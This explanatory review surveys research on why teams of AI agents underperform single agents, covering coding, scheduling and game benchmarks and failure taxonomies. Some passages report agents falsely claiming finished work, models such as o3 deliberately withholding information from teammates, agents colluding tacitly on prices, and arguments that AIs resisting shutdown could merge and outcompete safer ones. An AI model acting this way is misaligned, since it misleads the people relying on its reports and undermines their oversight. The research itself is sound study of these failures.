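The single agent gets worse too, because the total amount of data grows with the team, so the relative loss from working together can rise while the gap in percentage points shrinks. The gap is 51 points with ten agents' worth of data but only 10 with a hundred agents' worth, because the single agent then fails nine times out of ten. The table's overall pattern is more reliable than its exact figures. Its source figures imply that pairs succeeded about 62% of the time across all three levels, while Liu and colleagues elsewhere give an average of 34% for pairs running this model.

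Success on the hardest tasks fell to zero at 50 or more agents, partly because a run succeeds only if every agent submits the right answer. If 50 agents each had an independent 95% chance of being right, all of them would be right only 8% of the time.

Partial correctness is a more lenient measure. In a sorting task, it depends on the longest part of each agent's list that is in the right order, so a list with one number out of place fails the task but gets nearly full marks. The large teams scored 8–16% on this measure, so they were not close to succeeding. Even these scores may overstate their progress, because a list of 500 numbers in random order contains, on average, an ordered sequence of about 40 numbers if gaps are allowed, which is 8% of the list.

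Agents in larger teams also sent fewer messages to each teammate, even though they needed to share more information. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the strongest of the three models tested, each agent sent each teammate an average of 2.8 messages in teams of two and 0.14 in teams of a hundred. An agent in a team of a hundred therefore sent about 14 messages in total, while a sorting task needs data from all hundred agents.

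Some agents stopped gathering data too soon. One answered after contacting only 28 of 100 agents, and got 208 instead of 114. Others exchanged many messages but didn't reach agreement. In one calculation, 86 agents submitted the same number and the other 14 submitted various others. Some agents had all the information they needed but made an arithmetic mistake.

Yet the agents often organised themselves sensibly. When they had to find the largest number, nearly all of them sent their results to one agent, which is the most efficient arrangement. On the hardest tasks, doing this hurt performance because the central agent had too much to process.

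### Where conversations go wrong

Sun and colleagues looked more closely at pairs of agents, testing 11 models on 32 kinds of puzzle, including mazes, questions about networks and scheduling problems. A single agent saw the whole puzzle and could revise its answer once. In the paired version, two copies of the same model each saw part of the puzzle and could exchange up to 50 messages. The coordination "tax" is the difference between the single agent's average score and the pair's.

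The weakest models lost about half their solo score. More capable models lost less, and every model lost most on spatial puzzles and least on problems with constraints, such as scheduling. On the constraint problems, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents and pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents beat the single agent. An ideal single agent would do at least as well as a pair, but a real one can miss things that come up in conversation. Greater ability may not help with every part of teamwork, however. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in a setting where agents were told to help their teammates and lost nothing by doing so, and found that capability did not predict how much they cooperated.

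From descriptions of 700 failed conversations, Sun and colleagues identified four stages at which pairs lose the answer:

- **Grounding:** an agent states something that neither agent's information supports. In one street-map puzzle, an agent swapped rows and columns and reported walls where there were none. Its partner never challenged the list, and the false walls shaped their route.
- **Querying:** neither agent asks for a specific fact that it lacks. Two agents with six clues each took turns announcing clues and never asked for one. They got one of 12 answers right.
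- **Integration:** the agents decide without putting their information together. One pair agreed on the first step through a maze and then ended the conversation.
- **Re-derivation:** an agent accepts its partner's answer without checking it. In another maze, one agent drew a combined map, proposed a route and ended the task in the same message, so its partner never had a chance to retrace the route.

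Two thirds of failed conversations went wrong in at least two of these stages. About 13% went wrong in none, so the list does not explain every failure. Another language model labeled the conversations, and it agreed fairly well with human experts on the first three stages but less well on re-derivation.

Sun and colleagues then added four instructions to the agents' prompts, one for each stage. Together these closed about 38% of the gap, with a margin of error of 14 points. Without the instruction to recheck the partner's answer, the improvement fell to about 10%. This is stronger evidence than the labels alone that checking matters, because the researchers changed the behaviour and measured the effect. Most of the gap remained, so either the agents did not fully follow the instructions or something else was also going wrong.

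### One agent for each user

Unlike teammates solving a puzzle, agents that work for different people may want different outcomes. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams of agents that shared a resource but each served a different user. It compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served every user. The 77 scenarios covered a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. All but the three code-queue scenarios form the MAMUBench benchmark.

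Some of the largest losses came in the computing-budget task, where 4 to 16 researchers each had jobs to run overnight and the budget could not cover them all. Teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the value of the best possible plan, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Teams that could not communicate achieved 7%. As teams of the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. This resembles loafing in human teams, but the experimenters suspect that no agent took responsibility for deciding whose jobs should come first.

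In the clinic, urgent patients needed appointments on a full calendar, so an agent had to rebook someone with a routine appointment to make room. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 93% for the coordinator. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, teams succeeded 93% of the time and the coordinator 97%, so for this model, spreading the facts over several calls accounted for most of the gap.

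Missing information mattered less for Opus 5. In the scattered scenarios, some agent had every relevant fact by the end of the run for 80% of the patients whom Opus 5 teams failed. Many of those agents had booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Opus 5 teams also succeeded more often when their agents could not message each other (81% compared with 70%), perhaps because the agents could still read shared patient notes.

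In the group orders and bookings, messages usually reached the right agent but often too late. One user in each group made a specific request, such as having only a side dish. The agent responsible for the order or booking was sent this request at least 94% of the time, but had it in view only 47–67% of the time when it placed the order or booking.

The remedies that worked were specific to the problem:

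- **A team leader for the computing budget.** Teams with an extra agent that directed the others beat leaderless teams at every size. With instructions to rank jobs by value, they also beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight, but not sixteen.
- **Clear priorities for the code queue.** The coordinator achieved 92–93% of the best possible value and ordinary teams about 80%. Teams reached 97% when the agents knew the release manager's order of priority and a leader dropped the last item.
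- **Firm instructions in the clinic.** Researchers told agents to insist on a same-day appointment, to use information from any caller and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5, above the coordinator in both cases. The coordinator worked without these instructions, which might have helped it too.
- **A block on ordering with unread messages.** When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders and bookings with this block, 73% honoured the request, compared with 46% in a plain rerun. Letting only a leader place the order gave 47%, so it made almost no difference.

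These results are evidence against a fixed loss from coordination, because small changes removed much of it. They also show that more computing power does not guarantee a better result. Running MAMUBench once with every arrangement took about 5.4 billion tokens, and the Opus 5 teams that could talk used 3.4 billion of them.

### Short tasks and new teams

All of these experiments were short, and no team had more than 100 agents. The single agents in Kim and colleagues' study averaged about seven turns per task, and the clinic scenarios covered one simulated morning. Each run began with agents that had never worked together, like the strangers in many experiments on human groups. They had little chance to learn which teammate was reliable, agree on a format for their files, or notice that a way of dividing the work kept failing.

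*MAC-Bench* (2026) compares a single agent with four team systems on 48 business and software tasks, each with a two-hour limit. One team system, Meta-Team, can adapt on separate practice tasks, but the researchers freeze its teams before the test begins, so they measure the benefit of earlier practice and not of learning during the tasks.

Longer projects could narrow the gap by giving agents more time to settle into a routine, or widen it by giving their copies of the work more time to diverge. The clinic instructions suggest that a good routine can add more than 20 points. But people wrote those instructions, and we don't yet know whether agents that worked together for weeks would develop an equally good routine themselves.

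## How do AI agents get in each other's way?

Agents that share a job have to divide it, keep each other informed, do what they promised and combine the results. Any of these steps can fail, and an early mistake often stays hidden until someone runs the combined work. Most of the detailed evidence comes from programming, where researchers can save every message and version of the code and test whether the final program works.

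### Two features, one program

Khatua and colleagues built the 652 tasks in *CooperBench* from 12 open-source software libraries in four programming languages. In each task, two agents each add a feature to their own copy of the same program. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines of code, but they overlap, and the agents can learn about each other's code only through messages. The researchers tell the agents that the two copies will be merged, and instruct them to agree early on who edits which lines and to send a final status report.

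When both agents have finished, the researchers merge the copies with git, the standard version-control software. If the result fails the tests for either feature, they try a merge that keeps both agents' versions of any conflicting lines, and then a small language model trained to resolve conflicts. In the solo baseline, one agent builds both features.

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Share of solo score lost |
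|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% | 27% |
| All five | 32% | 17% | 46% |

Khatua and colleagues give the loss as 30% on average and as roughly half for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The "half" compares raw scores, as in the table's last column. The 30% is harder to reconcile with the counts, because the five models together lost 46%. The conference version of the abstract changes it to "at least 30%", which does work as a minimum. When the researchers adjusted for difficulty by giving equal weight to ten bands of tasks, from easy to hard, individual models lost between 32% and 54%, and the overall loss was 41%. All of these losses are shares of the solo score, and in percentage points no model lost more than about 22.

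Another result is better evidence that coordination is to blame. Khatua and colleagues found that pairs of the best models fail about half the time even on tasks where each agent can build its own feature alone, so weak coding can't explain the failures. Splitting the work isn't enough to explain them either, because pairs of human developers solved nine tasks in ten under the same constraints, compared with three in ten for agents.

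*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on rules that agent teams write for themselves, excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken. If those tasks were impossible to pass, the solo and team scores in the table are too low by the same proportion, so the share of the solo score that teams lose is still correct.

Larger groups did worse in a small test on 46 tasks, with success falling from 68.6% for two agents to 46.5% for three and 30.0% for four. Pairs did worse on the full set, so these tasks must have been easier than most. Some decline was inevitable because every agent's feature has to work. If each agent independently had an 83% chance of delivering a feature that fitted, pairs would succeed 69% of the time, groups of three 57% and groups of four 47%. The real scores fell faster than that, but more slowly than if every pair of agents had its own independent chance of clashing,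 which would leave groups of three at 32% and groups of four at 10%.

The decline is sometimes less steep. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a set of planning tasks for agents that act in a simulated physical environment, average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. The strongest models' success rates stayed fairly stable as teams grew, while one weak model's rate fell from 16.9% to 7.7%.

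### Dividing the work

Each *CooperBench* agent was assigned its own feature. When nobody assigns the parts, identical agents tend to pick the same one. In an early version of Anthropic's computer-game project, 30 agents came online at once, and 18 of them created a branch (a named line of work in git) called "mvp-game-loop". The name suggests that all 18 had also chosen the same first task, building a minimal version of the game.

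Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their underlying model, the software around it and what they have read so far. When all three match, agents make the same choices, even if they could have chosen almost anything. Being able to talk to each other did not solve the problem. In another trial, the researchers asked a group of agents to work together while each built something impressive. Over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

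Yet identical agents can also divide work well with almost no discussion, as Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*. They placed two to six simulated robots on a 20 × 20 grid with obstacles and one goal per robot. Each robot had to reach a different goal, and the team's score was the number of steps until the last robot arrived. A separate copy of the same language model made each robot's choices. Every copy saw the full map and a table of distances, ranked the goals and shared its ranking once.

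If two robots competed for the same goal, each copy had to name the robot that should get it, without knowing the other's answer. Suppose robot 1 is 3 steps from the disputed goal and 5 from the alternative, while robot 2 is 4 and 8 steps from them. The team finishes in 5 steps if both copies name robot 2, and in 8 if both name robot 1. If the copies disagree, they lose time and try once more. After a second disagreement, the program picks a robot at random.

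The researchers compared this method with a fixed rule that always gives the disputed goal to the lowest-numbered robot. They ran seven small open-weight models on 100 maps, five times each.

| Model | Agreed at first attempt | Average steps, fixed rule | Average steps, agents choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 14.1 | 13.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 14.4 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 18.1 | 15.4 |
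| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 16.2 | 14.8 |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 15.3 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 18.2 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 18.3 | 17.4 |

Five of the seven models settled more than 90% of conflicts at the first attempt, and the two Gemma models came close to the best possible average of 13.2 steps. The Llama models did much worse. Most conflicts involved two robots, which would agree half the time if they answered at random.

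These results are compatible with the 18 identical branches. The robots also collided at first, with 8,511 conflicts in 3,500 runs, or more than two per run. They recovered because the researchers had turned the problem into one where similarity helps. The question "Which robot should take this goal?" has the same best answer for every copy, and each robot had a number to identify it. Anthropic's agents needed to give different answers to "What should I work on?" and had little to tell them apart.

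The robots also had advantages that most working agents lack. They knew that their partners were identical models, they had complete information, and they were given a list of options with the distances already calculated. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that keep their own private information. In one type, no agent discovers that a teammate could do the job, so a sensible rule for assigning work would be little help.

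A leader can also divide the work badly. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a job in which the coding tool Kimi Code had to rebuild a software library. One sub-agent received the files for the library and another received the files for its tests, but neither received a complete description of the functions that the two sets of files had to share.

### Keeping each other informed

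One pair of agents in *CooperBench* worked on a function that groups items, such as users by city. One agent had to add an option that controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same group. The other had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options belonged in the same few lines of code, where the function lists its inputs.

The agents exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about where to edit. They agreed on a range of lines and on whose option would come first. But the option for capital letters needed a default setting, which should have been "False". The first agent used "False", while its partner reported adding the same option with "True". Neither noticed the mismatch, and the task failed. Khatua and colleagues say a single message about the default would have prevented the failure.

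*CooperBench* distinguishes spatial coordination, which is agreement on where to edit, from semantic coordination, which is agreement on what to build. The difference explains why messages between agents reduced edit conflicts without raising the success rate. With git's standard merge alone, messages would have looked mildly useful, since pairs succeeded 10.7% of the time on average if they could send messages and 8.6% if they could not. After all the merging steps, the figures were 17.1% and 17.6%, because messages had mainly prevented collisions that the later steps could often repair.

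The agents also spent up to 20% of their steps talking to each other. When an agent proposed a plan in its very first message, edit conflicts occurred 29% of the time, compared with 52% otherwise. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and asked fewer questions for each plan they proposed. This doesn't prove that asking questions does harm, because agents probably ask more when they are already having trouble.

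Other agents fail to share anything. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested agents that had a shared memory store but no instruction to coordinate. In one set of runs, GPT-6 Astra agents coordinated in all 50 scenarios, agents running the much smaller GPT-5-nano coordinated in 45 of 49, and agents running one of Google's Pro models never did. In the main experiment, the differences between models came mostly from whether agents wrote to the store, and much less from whether they read it.

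Some agents withhold useful information even when told to help. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, teams running OpenAI's o3 earned 17% of the best possible group revenue, while teams running the weaker o3-mini earned 50%. To test whether agents were unable to cooperate or unwilling to, the researchers automated one side of the communication and found that several capable models were actively withholding information.

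Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a hidden-profile test, in which the shared facts favour the wrong one of two options. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups running the other models did so only 17–36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

### Keeping promises

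Agents that share a plan may not carry it out. One *CooperBench* agent promised to insert a check at the start of a function, gave the exact line numbers and later reported the work as complete, but the merged program didn't contain the check. Another agent said it had added two settings to a piece of code, but only one was there. In each case, the partner had relied on the claim and had no way to look at the other agent's copy of the code.

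Agents also break agreements about who does what. Stanford HAI quotes an exchange in which one agent warned its partner that adding a certain section would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part. It did so but got that part wrong. The merge kept the partner's version, and the first agent's feature failed its tests.

Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may be partly responsible. Developers train models to be wary of claims they cannot check, because users may try to mislead them. Such a model might discount a partner's report about code it cannot see, and carry on as if the partner had done nothing. This is only a hypothesis, and the broken promises suggest the opposite problem, because those partners were too trusting. Making agents more trusting in general would stop them from discounting accurate reports, but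 it would also make them rely more on promises that their partners break.

Evidence would help with both. An agent could paste the exact line it wrote into its message, so that its partner can match that line instead of trusting a summary. Successful pairs sometimes did something similar. Either they gave each agent a specific range of lines and both confirmed the split, or one agent offered two fully described plans and the other picked one. Such exchanges were rare, but the agents made them without being told to.

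### Combining the results

Two pieces of work can be correct on their own, merge without overlapping edits and still fail together. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a program that looks up prices in a database. One agent makes the program faster by having it keep a copy of each price it looks up, and adjusts the existing update function to delete a price's copy when it changes that price. Meanwhile, a second agent adds a function that updates many prices at once. This function writes straight to the database, because the copies did not exist when the second agent started. After the merge, a price can fall from 100 to 80 while the program still reports 100.

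To measure this kind of interference, Xia and colleagues run the same tests on each agent's patch (its set of changes) and on the two patches combined:

interference = |F_merged \ (F_A ∪ F_B)|

F_A and F_B are the sets of tests that fail with each patch alone, and F_merged is the set that fails with both patches applied. The formula counts the tests that fail only in combination. If patch A alone fails test 4, patch B alone fails test 5, and the merged program fails tests 4, 7 and 9, the interference is 2 (tests 7 and 9). One mistake can cause several failures, so the count doesn't measure how serious the damage is. Each patch must also pass the tests for its own task, so that weak coding doesn't affect the result.

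In the first experiment, an agent wrote short pieces of code that called four existing functions. At the same time, a scripted patch that the agent could not see changed some of those functions by renaming them, requiring an extra input or altering the type of result. When the patch renamed functions or required an extra input, the agent's code failed for exactly as many functions as the patch had changed. A message of about 130 tokens describing the changes cut the average interference across all three kinds of change from 2.50 failed tests to 0.04.

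The researchers then made the same kinds of change to 12 real functions in Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Interference occurred in 105 of 108 runs (97%), although the patches had merged without conflicts. When the agent received a message describing the change, 89 of 108 runs (82%) succeeded.

Xia and colleagues got a very different result with real pairs of tasks. They took 417 pairs from Django's history, had agents attempt the tasks separately and merged the patches. Only one of 834 runs showed interference. An earlier analysis had found much more interference, but it had tested each patch alone only on its own task's tests, then tested the merged program on both tasks' tests. If a patch by itself broke the other task's tests, the failure appeared only after the merge and was counted as interference.

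The 97% and the one in 834 are both poor guides to everyday work. The researchers designed the constructed tasks so that an agent without the latest information would almost certainly fail. Failure was less likely on the historical tasks, because human programmers had already reviewed the original changes and made them compatible. The researchers also discarded about 36% of one batch of candidate pairs because the human patches edited the same lines. The formula may also miss some problems. Taken literally, it leaves out any test of a new feature, because that test fails whenever only the other agent's patch is present. If the researchers applied it this way to the historical pairs, they would have caught only damage to functions that already worked.

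The messages in this study helped far more than those in *CooperBench*, probably because Xia and colleagues generated them from a finished change. Each message was therefore complete and accurate, and the agent receiving it only had to adapt its own code. *CooperBench* agents had to describe work in progress to a partner whose code was also changing. Agents can evidently use good information, but nobody has shown that they can supply it to each other as reliably.

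Giving the agents one shared copy would let them see each other's changes sooner, but it would also let them overwrite each other's work. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* describes a sub-agent that replaced two files in a shared folder with versions based on a different layout. In the same study, a final check failed after four sub-agents had each written part of a program. The main agent inspected the program's normal output but ignored its error messages, although it knew that the new version handled errors differently.

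Agents can avoid most interference by staying out of each other's files. In Anthropic's game project, groups running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but the typical agent wrote nearly all of the code in its files itself. None of the resulting games was good. Staying out of each other's files works only when the parts of a project have little to do with each other.

### Which causes are most common?

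Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed *CooperBench* runs by hand and assigned each a main cause:

- **Expectation (42%):** an agent clearly described its work, but its partner acted as though that work did not exist.
- **Commitment (32%):** an agent did not do what it had promised.
- **Communication (26%):** the agents did not pass on what was needed, for example because one ignored a direct question.

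These percentages represent 21, 16 and 13 runs, so each is uncertain by 12 to 14 points, and the order could easily change with a larger sample. According to the conference version of the abstract, agents also had trouble using version-control tools to coordinate as they worked.

A sample of 50 failed runs is better at showing which kinds of failure exist than how common they are. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into six broad categories and 26 specific types. Random samples of 50 runs were enough to find all six categories and, on average, 81% of the types. Poor information sharing was among the rarest types, whereas Khatua and colleagues attributed a quarter of *CooperBench* failures to communication.

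The best-known classification of multi-agent failures is MAST, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They studied seven systems for running teams of agents, and their public dataset now contains 1,642 labelled runs. MAST has 14 types of failure in three groups. The largest group, with somewhat over two fifths of the failures, concerns system design, and includes agents disobeying the task description or repeating finished steps. About a third of the failures are "inter-agent misalignment", such as ignoring a teammate's input or failing to ask for clarification. The rest involve stopping too early or checking the result badly.

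MAST attributes a smaller share of failures to interactions between agents than *CooperBench* does. But Khatua and colleagues designed the *CooperBench* tasks to cause coordination problems, while for MAST, Cemri and colleagues recorded whatever went wrong. Many failures in MAST, such as repeating a step or misreading instructions, can also happen with a single agent, so they are not strictly coordination failures.

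Even the "misalignment" group is broader than it sounds. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) searched this group for cases where an agent had clearly failed to consider what a teammate knew, believed or intended. They excluded 258 of the 423 runs in their initial pool because the "teammate" was only a program that executed code. They later reviewed 242 runs from other systems and found 39 clear cases, or 16%. The true share may be higher, because they counted only cases that could also be made into a usable test question.

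The MAST runs come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which are now well behind the best, and from teams that shared a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* points out that some of MAST's failure types, such as losing the conversation history, assume a single shared process and do not arise when each agent keeps its own record. The mix of causes also depends on the model. Ishfaq and Melo examined misaligned runs of MetaGPT, one of the team systems, and found a clear failure to track a teammate in 28 of 53 runs with GPT-4o, 4 of 47 with Claude and none of 86 with CodeLlama.

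## Are the losses shrinking as models and team designs improve?

Some of the losses are shrinking. Groups running one of Anthropic's newest models pool their information far better than groups running the company's other models. But some strong models coordinate worse than weaker ones, and a team design that helps with one job may do nothing for another.

### The argument for cheap coordination

Long before anyone could test teams of language models, some writers expected AIs to coordinate more easily than people. In a mailing-list message titled *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) described two ways companies can cooperate. They can trade, but they must bargain and enforce contracts, and they may miss good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Or they can merge, which avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep everyone in the larger company working for its owners. Dai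 suggested that merging might suit AIs better than it suits companies, because two AIs could create a third that pursues the goals of both.

In the simplest version, each AI has a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome by how much the AI wants it. If A's function is U_A and B's is U_B, the merged AI picks whatever scores highest on

U = w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B

Here w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much A's goals count. A and B still have to bargain over w, but once the merged AI has replaced them, neither needs to check that the other keeps its promises.

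Dai returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, arguing that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that doesn't. Safer AIs might therefore find fewer partners and lose out to less safe ones.

There are also reasons to expect easy coordination without merging. An operator can start a huge number of copies of a model, all with whatever values its training produced. The copies can exchange text much faster than people can talk. A copy can also predict what another will do by working out what it would do itself.

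Critics reply that merging is a poor fit for today's agents because a language model contains no explicit utility function to add to another's. Defenders answer that two AIs could still negotiate over the values of a jointly built successor. But each would need to verify that the successor had the agreed values, and nobody can yet reliably read a model's values from its internal workings. Software that can copy itself elsewhere may also be able to break a deal and escape punishment more easily than a person could.

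Shared values don't supply shared information either. Two copies with the same goal of producing a working program still have to tell each other which functions they have changed. Agents can communicate quickly, but briefing another agent may save little over doing the job itself because, as Anthropic points out, passing on context takes an agent about as much work as acting on it. A person, by contrast, can sometimes save a week of work with a ten-minute meeting.

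Being alike helps copies only if the choice they share still works when all of them make it, and otherwise it can hurt them. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product, and each tried to maximise its own profit. They had no direct way to communicate, but they coordinated tacitly by matching each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. In another experiment, the agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the players do best together if they all cooperate but each is tempted to defect. These agents could talk, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their rewards.

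### Five models build a game

Anthropic's computer-game project tested whether newer models handle interdependent work better. Each swarm had 12 hours to build a browser-based text fantasy game. The swarms ranged from 10 to 80 agents, and each swarm ran on one of five Claude models. Every agent had its own virtual machine, and each swarm shared a forum and a code repository.

The researchers tracked how many of the swarm's pull requests were merged. A pull request is a proposal to add a set of changes to the main program. They also measured code sharing, which is how much of an agent's files other agents wrote. If p is the fraction of a file that the agent wrote itself, its score is

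code sharing = Σ p(1 − p) / Σ p

summed over all the files it worked on. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.18, and an agent that wrote half of each scores 0.5.

In swarms of 80 agents, the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, merged few of the pull requests they opened. The Sonnet swarms opened 876 and the Opus swarms opened 980, or about one per agent per hour. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The merged share fell steeply as these swarms grew.

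With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, agents avoided the conflicts by staying out of each other's files. Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, was the only one whose agents worked on the same files and still merged most of their changes, though code sharing was fairly low for every model. Anthropic's Sonnet models are smaller than its Opus models, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement.

The result is encouraging because Sonnet 5 agents can evidently combine more of their work than older agents could, but the merged changes aren't necessarily useful. The games were all bad, with baffling interfaces and very steep learning curves. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games, so it may have little to do with coordination. The researchers also didn't compare the swarms with a single agent, so the experiment doesn't measure a coordination gap.

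Telling the agents how to organise themselves made little difference. The basic prompt asked them to form teams and work together. A second prompt listed the teams they should form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing, and a third made one agent the CEO. In Paliskara and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a leader greatly improved how a team shared out a computing budget. This may be because that leader needed to know less. A leader can share out a budget from one ranked list of jobs, but the leader of a game project has to keep up with code that dozens of agents are changing.

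### Pooling facts and spotting lies

The clearest sign of progress comes from Anthropic's hidden-profile test, in which groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups running the other models. The Mythos 5 groups scored about 15 points below a single agent with all the facts, while the other groups scored 64 to 83 points below. Each model played 400 rounds, so the margin of error is at most 5 points.

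Anthropic concludes that performance rises with a model's intelligence. But the scores look more like a jump than a steady climb, because every model except Mythos 5 did worse than a coin toss. Someone who had tested only the other models would have had little reason to expect Mythos 5 to score 85%. Low scores from today's models are therefore weak evidence about how the next ones will perform.

To do well, an agent has to realise that a fact only it knows is important, and the others have to believe it over the apparent consensus. Anthropic also ran a test that rewards doubting other agents. One agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent wasn't warned that a scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so the lies would eventually contradict honest reports. At higher rates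 of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

A more trusting model would do better on the first test and worse on the second. Mythos 5 did well on both, so it seems to have become better at judging which claims to believe. But the second test measured individual judgement rather than teamwork, because it used scripted scouts and only one real agent.

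### Capable models that don't cooperate

Other tests give less reason to think that general ability will solve the problem. In the experiment behind *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, ten copies of a model played 20 rounds of a simple information-sharing game, with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory listed who held what. Agents could ask for pieces, send them and submit finished tasks without penalty, and they kept any pieces they sent. All the agents had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue.

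The best strategy is to ask for everything you need, send whatever others ask for and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A simple program that followed these rules finished 204 tasks. To find out why the models finished fewer, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the program made all the requests, the agents mainly had to decide whether to share. When it answered all the requests, they only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks.

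| Model | Ordinary game, % of best possible | Requests automated | Sharing automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

OpenAI's o3 played almost perfectly when others were certain to share, so it understood the game. Its problem was that it didn't share enough itself, answering only 60% of requests in the ordinary game. In 39% of its private thoughts, it explicitly planned to withhold information or bargain with it. One agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no trading. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never reasoned this way.

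The researchers also describe o3-mini as unwilling to share, but the evidence for that is weaker. In the ordinary game, it answered 95% of requests and completed about three times as many tasks as when the program made the requests. Simple unwillingness to share would not explain this. The agents may have struggled with the number of requests, because the program asked every holder for every missing piece in every round.

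The study found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its score in the game, with a correlation of 0.16. With only eight models, though, the true correlation could be between about −0.6 and 0.8, so the result doesn't rule out a strong link. The models also date from 2025. The study gives firmer evidence that a highly capable model can fail at an easy form of teamwork.

These losses were also fairly easy to reduce. A bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a finished task, raised o3's score from 17% to about 49% of the best possible. Spelling out the best strategy in the prompt doubled GPT-5-mini's score to about 77%.

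### Acting at the right moment

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) used a harder and much longer game called ALEM. Teams of three agents explore a world, gather resources, craft tools and fight monsters. Some tasks require two or three agents to act on the same target in the same step. In others, one agent starts the task and another has to finish it within a short time. The researchers scored these coordination tasks separately from ordinary ones, with each score given as a percentage of the maximum reward.

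The table gives some of the results for the hardest setting.

| Team | Ordinary tasks | Coordination tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Average of 13 language models | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| Agents trained on the game for a billion steps | 13.6% | 17.6% |
| Three people | 24.4% | 18.9% |

The human players were three of the researchers, who played one two-hour session. They completed only 455 of the 10,000 possible steps, so they would probably have scored higher with more time. Gemini's coordination score is close to theirs, but it had far longer to reach it.

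Models that did better on ordinary tasks usually coordinated better too. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the two scores in the hardest setting is about 0.7, and it rises to 0.94 without GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 came second on ordinary tasks but coordinated worse than much smaller models. Its agents traded resources more than Gemini's did, but they revived fallen teammates half as often. GPT-5.4's results support Tessera and colleagues' conclusion that individual competence does not imply competence at coordination.

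Better reasoning may also reduce coordination losses, even if some models remain exceptions. With its reasoning turned down to the lowest setting, Gemini scored 45% lower on coordination and 25% lower on ordinary tasks.

Removing the agents' ability to send messages did more damage. Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, while its ordinary score fell only from 13.8% to 11.6%. In *CooperBench*, messages made no difference to the success rate. This is probably because agents in ALEM often need to agree only on a target and a time, so even a very short message can help, while two programmers have to agree on what their code will do, which takes much more detail.

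ALEM also offers some support for the idea that copies of the same model coordinate more easily. The researchers tested six mixed-model teams. All six scored lower on coordination than the same models did in teams of identical copies, by 3.3 points on average, although five did better on ordinary tasks. Coordination also depended on which model had which role. One mixed team scored 5.0% with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% after the researchers rotated the roles to make Gemini the miner, still below the 11.9% that its members averaged in uniform teams.

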